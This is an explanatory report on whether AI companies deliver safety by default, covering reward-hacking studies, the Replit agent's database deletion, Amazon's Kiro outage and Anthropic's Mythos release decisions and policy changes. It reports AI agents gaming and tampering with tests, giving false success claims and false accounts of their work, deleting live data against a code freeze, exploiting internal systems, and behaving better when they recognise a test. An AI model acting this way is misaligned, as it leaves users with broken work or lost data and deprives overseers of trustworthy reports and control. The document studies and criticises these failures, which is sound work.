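| 1 | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 89.4% | 2.6% |

Real training methods are more complicated, but they also strengthen whatever behaviour scored well. The example suggests that cheating will grow fastest on problems that are too hard for the model, and companies need hard problems to make a model better. Rogero cites an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, continued training OpenAI's o3 model. As training went on, o3 increasingly did what the grader would reward when that conflicted with human instructions.

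Better tests help, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can do. A measured score and a score for what people actually want are a hackable pair if some change in the model's strategy raises the first and lowers the second. In *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that when a model can choose any strategy, including ones that involve chance, two different scores are always hackable unless one of them is the same for every strategy. (Two scores that rank every strategy the same way don't count as different.) If the model has only a limited set of strategies, useful scores that cannot be hacked do exist. The theorem doesn't show how easily a model will find the harmful change, so it doesn't make testing futile, but it does mean engineers cannot rely on better tests to rule out reward hacking altogether.

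### Released models in 2025

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), the company's published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the problem. The model sometimes returned the values a test expected, much like the payroll function, and sometimes changed the tests to match its own output. It usually did so after several honest attempts had failed, and it often left a code comment marking the special case.

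Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during training. Trial users had not noticed it because it was rare in normal use, but automatic classifiers, programs that search training records for unwanted behaviour, detected it. Anthropic then made changes that "significantly reduced" it before release, and advised customers to ask for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files. The card doesn't give the rate of cheating before or after Anthropic's changes.

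Anthropic did better here than OpenAI did two months later with an update that made its model flatter users, because Anthropic found the fault before release and told customers about it. But it released the model with only a partial fix and left some of the checking to users. It had good reason to want code that didn't cheat on tests, but apparently did not know how to get it reliably.

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, reported that the newest models of several companies were reward hacking. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, mention one case in which a model tampered with the clock that timed its program. METR also tested whether different instructions would help, and Rogero reproduces the results:

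| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The round percentages suggest about 20 attempts per instruction. With so few, the gap between 80% and 95% could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that asking for intended methods increases cheating. But the cheating rate was at least 70% under every instruction.

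*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which adapts some tests from METR and elsewhere, also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Because it can be hard to tell whether a model solved a problem or found a trick, Zhong and colleagues created tests that a model can pass only by cheating. They took problems from two established collections, LiveCodeBench (short programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (faults from real software projects), and changed the tests to contradict the written description of the task, so that any program following the description would fail. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime.

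The researchers altered a single expected answer in one version and added a test that contradicted an existing one in the other. For SWE-bench, they kept only problems where the original correct repair failed the altered tests. They instructed each model to follow the description and not to modify the tests.

When one expected answer in the tests was altered, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench problems and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems. On SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50%. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's models improved less.

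Zhong and colleagues then tried several remedies on problems with contradictory tests:

| Remedy | Problems | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

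The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. METR's wordings forbade cheating without offering a way to give up, which may be why they had so little effect. But the models and tasks were different, and the option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but models then solved fewer ordinary problems. Giving models several tries raised the average share of ordinary problems solved from 80% to 83%, and the average share of impossible ones passed by cheating from 33% to 38%. A company that compares scores on ordinary problems without measuring cheating will therefore leave the tests visible and allow many tries, even though both choices increase cheating.

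Impossible tests are rare in real work, so these percentages don't measure how often customers receive fake solutions. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken review. Transluce found both often and rated nearly 2% of sessions as severe.

### Whether the rates have fallen by 2026

Anthropic's own tests show improvement. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks:

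| Task and instructions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, ordinary instructions | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen, ordinary instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than any of Anthropic's earlier models, but it still cheated on more than a third of the coding problems when nobody told it not to. These tests can also go wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic corrected figures for impossible tasks in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

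Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. Rogero reports that METR found Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. In June the software company Cursor examined 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on a coding benchmark, and judged that 63% of its successes came from looking up a known solution. The same month, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, so he had reason to collect alarming cases. But he also reports that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more, and that one of them, SpecBench, found that they cheat less.

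The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have been an extreme case, in which a fault that can leave a customer without working code led to a break-in at another company. According to Rogero, OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to cheat on tests the company had set them. They had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months, which the company discovered only when the system crashed in early July. After this clear warning, OpenAI took away the agents' administrator rights, repaired the weaknesses and went on training. The attacks on Hugging Face and several other victims followed within days.

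Newer Claude models initially appear to do much better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished outside benchmark in November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, in about 30%. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice suspected the runs marked as cheating had been misgraded, but a closer look showed that the model had given false figures for what its own code did.

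peralice then added one sentence to a task on which the models often cheated, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). This is a single task, and peralice calls the work "very tentative", but it raises the possibility that the newest model behaves better when it recognises a test.

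Anthropic's findings are similar. The company looks inside its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test and choose their actions accordingly. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Measured rates of cheating have fallen for Anthropic's models, but some of the fall may be due to models getting better at recognising tests.

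### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to cheat during training also became far more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded those acts. Training on human ratings removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a company that tested only ordinary chats would have thought the problem was solved.

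The remedy that worked best was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was much weaker. One explanation is that cheating teaches a model to disobey only when it goes against the model's instructions. Rogero says that the reasons are still poorly understood, and that the researchers recommend the method only as one layer of protection.

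*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms the main result and tests the explanation. Misbehaviour rose when models began to reward hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to. With inoculation prompts, models that cheated scored about as well as those that never had. The researchers then trained a model on documents written to convince it of the same idea, that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when questioned, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating, but the belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that developers cannot judge how a model will behave by asking what it believes.

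Inoculation has gaps too. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour so that it appears only in particular contexts. If so, a model may pass a company's tests because they do not include those contexts.

More direct methods also have limits. Rogero cites work by Alibaba's Qwen team showing that penalties for specific kinds of cheating reduce the problem without ending it. Earlier research at OpenAI found that penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating can teach it to hide its intention and cheat anyway. The kind of added penalty that LeCun recommended in 2019 has at best partly fixed cheating, and the most successful method was to stop forbidding it during training.

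### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run many agents together, and each agent can read the others' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating passes from one agent to another. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using impossible problems from Zhong and colleagues' collection. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In many experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected".

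Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Saw an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| Saw an accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| Saw an unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
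| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little, but seeing an accepted cheat has a very large effect. Part of this comes from seeing a trick that works, since many agents copied even cheats labelled as rejected. The label adds to the effect. When Vaid changed only the label on identical code, agents copied the code far more often if it was marked "accepted".

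When agents could not see teammates' work, 4 of 68 cheated. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, raised this to 30 of 68. An engineer could easily write that sentence without thinking about safety, because it describes how the system works.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so the habit didn't last in these networks. It did carry over in a separate experiment, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty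 record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results don't show how often cheating starts to spread in real companies.

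Cheating has also spread among agents without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that Google DeepMind set to work on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and a shared library stored the resulting false proofs as good work. Other agents found them there while looking for good techniques, and the group eventually appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. Some agents reported the cheating to the group but could not stop it, according to the article.

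Vaid recommends ordinary engineering measures. A system should label code as accepted only after it passes tests hidden from the agents, and honest agents should be able to warn the others before the code receives that label. A company that follows this advice still has to know that its agents influence one another, which testing them one at a time will not reveal.

### Whether better training carries over

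Developers can train a model on examples of the behaviour they want, but no set of examples covers every task customers will give it, so the model also needs to behave well in situations its training left out.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models and a test of misbehaviour made of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas did carry over to its own behaviour, and its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how and why Claude should act.

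The success of those documents does not necessarily conflict with *Shallow Beliefs*, in which training on documents failed, because the two sets of documents had different purposes. Kutasov and colleagues used theirs to teach a model good conduct and the reasons for it. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* were meant to persuade a model that one kind of cheating was harmless, in the hope that learning to cheat would then do less damage.

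Kutasov and colleagues found a method that improves behaviour well beyond its own examples, which gives some real support to the case for safety by default. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is more cautious, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, which come from the same company seven months apart, are compatible, since some training carries over but developers cannot yet predict which training will.

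Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials in which an accepted cheat was in view, but it cheated in about 30% of runs on peralice's benchmark. A company that had used only Vaid's test to decide whether the model was ready would have concluded that it does not cheat.

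## The coding agent that deleted a company's database, July 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, a Californian software company, deleted the database of an app it was helping to build, after the user had told it to change nothing. A model that cheats on a test leaves its user with code that doesn't work, but an agent connected to live data can also destroy things the user already had. Software engineers had known for decades how to prevent such deletions, so the incident tests whether companies use the safeguards they already know about.

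### Nine days of vibe coding

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes an app in ordinary language and an agent writes it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He posted about it on X almost daily. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He spent $607.70 in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan.

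His mood changed around 17 July, when he complained that the agent was hiding faults behind made-up data and false test results. He had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, with the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" (LatestLY, *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, 2025). On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

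The agent wrote that it had run the command "npm run db:push". A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the latest version of the code. Programmers run it routinely on test databases, where mistakes do little harm. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty results, and that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every earlier version. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data.

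He went back to using Replit the next day. On 20 July he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like this, and said the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

### How much of the story is confirmed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He added that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which would explain its wrong advice about the rollback. In announcing its repair, Replit also confirmed that its apps had used one database for both testing and live customer data, according to PulseAugur's excerpts.

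Most of the remaining detail comes from Lemkin. The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that "production" is the right word for such a new project. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* refers carefully to "what appeared to be screenshots". Accounts differ on the context of Lemkin's best-known detail, that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. In SaaStr's account the warnings were about the code freeze, but The Register quotes the remark after describing a database of 4,000 invented people. Reports also disagree about whether Lemkin or Replit restored the data.

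The agent's explanation of its actions is the weakest evidence. A language model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer, not a record of what caused the action. This agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", though Lemkin had been using it for nine days. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claims about the database if he had known what he knew now.

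The lasting damage seems to have been small. Lemkin lost time and some trust in the product, but he got his data back and was offered a refund.

### Four old safeguards

The first missing safeguard was a separate test database. Engineers normally develop an app on test data and keep customers' records in a separate production database, so that a mistake during development can't affect those records. Bradley (2025), in *Replit AI*, notes that this is useful even without AI, because a developer may forget which database they are connected to or get a virus on their computer. Lemkin knew the rule, and wrote in one post that his chief technology officer had taught him never to touch the production database.

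Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs for its job. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975. An agent writing a new page for an app may need to change test records, but it doesn't need to delete real customers' records.

Software can also require a person's confirmation before it does something irreversible. The fourth safeguard is a backup that somebody has practised restoring. Replit had backups, and The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback. If Lemkin had rehearsed a rollback, he would have known at once that the agent was wrong.

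Replit's current documentation shows how much it has changed:

| Safeguard | Mid-July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | One database for testing and live data | Two databases for each app |
| Least privilege | Agent could change live data | Agent can only read a copy of live data |
| Confirmation | Only what the user told the agent | Publishing flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval |
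| Backups | Rollback worked, but the agent said it wouldn't | Agent can consult Replit's guidance on restoring data |

The most important repair, separate databases, arrived on the Monday after the incident, just three days after Lemkin's post, according to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*. The separate databases were at first a trial feature for new apps (Plushcap, 2025). Replit had probably started work on them earlier, since an undated summary on Plushcap lists them alongside security scanning, which Replit had released in May.

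Users had also asked for the feature. In the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user with a live app wanted to work on improvements without endangering customers' data. Someone replied that Replit did not directly allow separate databases and suggested technical workarounds. The company therefore had reason to know about the hazard, and Lemkin's post may mainly have made it urgent to fix.

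The full repair took longer than a weekend. Replit's documentation explains that, under its old system, copying an app left the copy and the original connected to the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026. One risk remains. When the user publishes, changes the agent made to the structure of the test database are applied to the live one. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit deletes the live data in that column.

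### Why capital letters did not help

The model receives an instruction in a prompt as text, along with the rest of the conversation, and generates its next action from all of it. A clear instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but nothing outside the model stops the action if the model produces it anyway.

Suppose an agent has been told to change nothing, but one in every 1,000 of its actions breaks that instruction, and it takes 200 actions a day. If each action carries the same independent risk, the chance of getting through a day without a violation is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Over nine days the chance falls to 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 17%, so the agent will probably break the instruction at least once in that time.

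Other software enforces a permission, whatever the model writes. In the standard language for databases, an engineer can enter this line:

```
GRANT SELECT ON contacts TO coding_agent;
```

It lets the account "coding_agent" read the table of contacts. If the account has no other rights, the database software checks the account and returns an error every time the agent tries to delete the records.

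Permissions are cruder than instructions because they can't separate deletions the user wants from deletions the user doesn't want, so an engineer has to block both or allow both. Someone also has to set the permissions correctly, and some instructions are hard to turn into permissions at all. SaaStr wrote after the repairs that users still couldn't enforce a true code freeze. Replit later added Plan Mode, which lets users discuss ideas with the agent without it changing anything, but this only helps users who remember to switch to it.

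### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in a service that customers use to track their spending. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed employees. They said that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage in parts of mainland China. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were wider than expected because of a human error.

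Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The newspaper's text, posted under the title *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes the company as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" and reports that it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with them.

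The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests. If the employees are right, the outage had two causes, the excessive permissions and the agent's decision to delete. Amazon's statement mentions only the first. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but Amazon published no figures on how often engineers would choose to do so.

Blaming "user error" still leaves the responsibility with Amazon, because the user was an Amazon engineer using Amazon's agent on an Amazon service. Amazon came closer to admitting this in March 2026, when it responded to another report, about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, that AI was not the cause, and that Amazon's systems had let an engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have".

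Backups don't protect data from an agent's mistakes if the agent can delete them too. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic's coding agent deleted a live system and its snapshots, which are stored copies of its data, with the loss of two and a half years of records. This case is much less well documented than the other two, but the hazard is easy to understand.

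### What developers who build on other companies' models worry about

The agent Lemkin used ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. Replit is therefore a downstream developer, a company that builds products on models someone else trained. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) investigated how such developers think about failure.

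The researchers interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and used 16 of the interviews. They recruited 13 of the developers by writing to 667 users of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and found the other five through their own contacts. They then surveyed 86 people who had built software with AI, recruited through a paid research platform. They also sorted all 874 cases in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025 by kind of failure, allowing more than one kind per case.

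| Failure | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Importance in survey (1 to 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Leaks of private data | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |

Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too much on a system, got the lowest importance score in the survey but appeared in almost a third of the incidents. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the scores are close together and 81% of respondents still called the problem very or extremely important. The incident database also depends on what the public notices, so it will contain few private leaks.

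The developers interviewed mostly thought about safety once they had something to test. Fourteen of the 16 tested their systems for failures, and 11 described correcting a model or system repeatedly until it behaved better. Only five studied the model's documentation for risks before choosing it, and only three considered who would use the software and what might harm those people. Some of the tests consisted of only a few randomly chosen questions. One developer admitted to testing for problems they had already seen, which left out the ones they didn't expect.

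The decision to keep test data and live data in one database comes early in a project, and testing the agent's answers won't reveal that it was a mistake. Gao and colleagues did not study Replit, and their sample was small and self-selected. But their results suggest how a company can test extensively and still miss this kind of hazard.

Half of the interviewees trusted the companies that supplied their models or data to have dealt with possible failures. One said that with Meta's models "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". But survey respondents complained that suppliers told them too little about the risks, ranking poor documentation and staff shortages as their joint biggest difficulties.

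### Model maker, product maker and user

Most of the responsibility for the deletion belongs to Replit, and Masad's reply accepted this. Responsibility depends on what each party could see and control, and Replit decided which database its agent could reach. It could have made the deletion impossible without improving the model. Anthropic could train its models to follow instructions more reliably, but it didn't make that decision about access. Lemkin controlled what he put into the app and whether he kept a copy elsewhere.

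Lemkin arguably shares the blame. He chose a fast, experimental tool and connected it to records he cared about. In the post announcing the deletion, he said he had got up excited to use Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes", so he kept using the agent knowing that it disobeyed this instruction. The Stack wondered whether he had simply failed to read the manual. People who want an agent to build an app in days have to give it a lot of freedom, and a company whose agent asked for approval at every step would lose them to a competitor.

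A safety engineer would reply that designers must allow for mistakes they can predict. Replit told customers that vibe coding made software "accessible to everyone", and it still says in its documentation that users do not have to be developers. Masad told the journalist Casey Newton that the company's whole mission was to let anyone make software. A company with that mission can expect customers who have never heard of a production database. A contributor to the forum thread *Change Management on Deployed Apps* wrote that separating the two databases is second nature to software people but newcomers need more help with it.

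I find the reply convincing for the deletion itself. Lemkin had heard of the rule and still broke it because, as SaaStr put it, "we never thought" the two databases would be the same one. He also didn't really choose broad access, since Replit offered no simple way to refuse it. Keeping the agent away from live data also seems to have slowed users down very little, because the agent can still experiment freely on the test database.

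The defence is stronger for what users do now, because Replit opens the live database in read-only mode and users must switch editing on before they can change records by hand. A user who then deletes the wrong table has chosen to leave read-only mode.

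## Decisions to release or hold back models at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Replit's main aim was to let anyone make software, while Anthropic and OpenAI name safety among their goals and employ researchers to look for dangers in new models. These two should be among the companies most likely to release only what their engineers think is safe. In 2026 Anthropic held back a model that it could have sold to the public, which is the best example of such restraint so far. But a few weeks earlier it had dropped a promise to stop work if it couldn't keep its models safe, and by the autumn researchers were leaving both companies in protest.

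### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

In tests before release, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could, without human help, discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that exploited them. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

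Skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought restricting the model's release sounded necessary, since the model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

Anthropic was mainly worried about what people would do with Mythos Preview. It called the model its best-aligned by essentially every measure it had, and rated the risk of catastrophe as low. But it reported that its models had rarely taken clearly forbidden actions, and even more rarely had seemed to hide them. Before letting staff use an early version widely, it ran a 24-hour review, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

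Anthropic noted when it announced the decision that its safety policy did not require the restriction. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. Engineers and managers evidently acted on a danger that their written rules had left out.

### Whether the danger was real

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is, and some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding a flaw separately from exploiting it, because an attacker has to do both.

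Epoch AI found a clear jump in models' ability to exploit flaws. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling to the public, was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

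The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had given the programme up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

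The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn writes that the institute could not tell whether the model could seriously threaten well-defended systems.

Anthropic was right about the more dangerous half of its claim, which is enough to justify a short delay even though the other half remains uncertain. If the company had overestimated the danger, some customers would have waited a few months for a better model, whereas underestimating it could have exposed a great deal of software to attack.

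### The public version, nine weeks later

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Software checks users' requests and can block those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic also released the same model with fewer safeguards to a restricted group, under the name Mythos 5 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

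Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, according to Anthropic, the weaker model takes over in under 5% of sessions and testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats the safeguards on any subject. Switching to a weaker model is close to the fail-safe remedy that Varshney and Alemzadeh borrowed from older engineering, because a doubtful request gets a less capable answer and most users notice nothing. Anthropic also keeps a record of all traffic for 30 days, which some business customers may dislike.

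The episode fits the case for safety by default well, because Anthropic looked for a hazard before release, found it, held the model back and built a safeguard. However, the restriction cost Anthropic less money than it seems, since the partners had access throughout and the price of Mythos Preview was more than twice what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. Hacking is also a danger that large software companies, several of them Anthropic's customers, understand and fear. A company has weaker reasons to hold back a model that flatters people, as OpenAI showed when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

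### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required, and it committed Anthropic to pausing development if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise. On the same day, staff began using the first early version of Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model. Nothing suggests that one event caused the other.

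The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards. But it moved some stronger future ones, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into its recommendations for the industry. It still promises to delay in some circumstances:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
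|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| One rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
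| Rivals go ahead with weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" here only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. It decided that Mythos Preview did not meet this standard, so the first two promises did not yet apply even to the model it held back.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

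*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the fullest outside assessment. The old promise always had an escape clause, which at first covered only extreme emergencies. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer honesty about it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They also welcome the regular reports on overall risk that Anthropic now promises, which cover some models it uses only internally.

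Yet they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits high risk in a report while defending the release, it will attract less attention from the press, and perhaps from regulators, than it would have by breaking a public promise.

Others thought the promise had never been worth much. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with admitting the change openly but wrote that releases would now depend on arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable.

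The commenter is right about the old promise, so the change is less dramatic than the headlines suggested. It is still important evidence about safety by default, because Anthropic had gone further than any other company in promising to hold back unsafe models, and it now says it cannot promise this without knowing what its rivals will do.

### Why a firm may not wait alone

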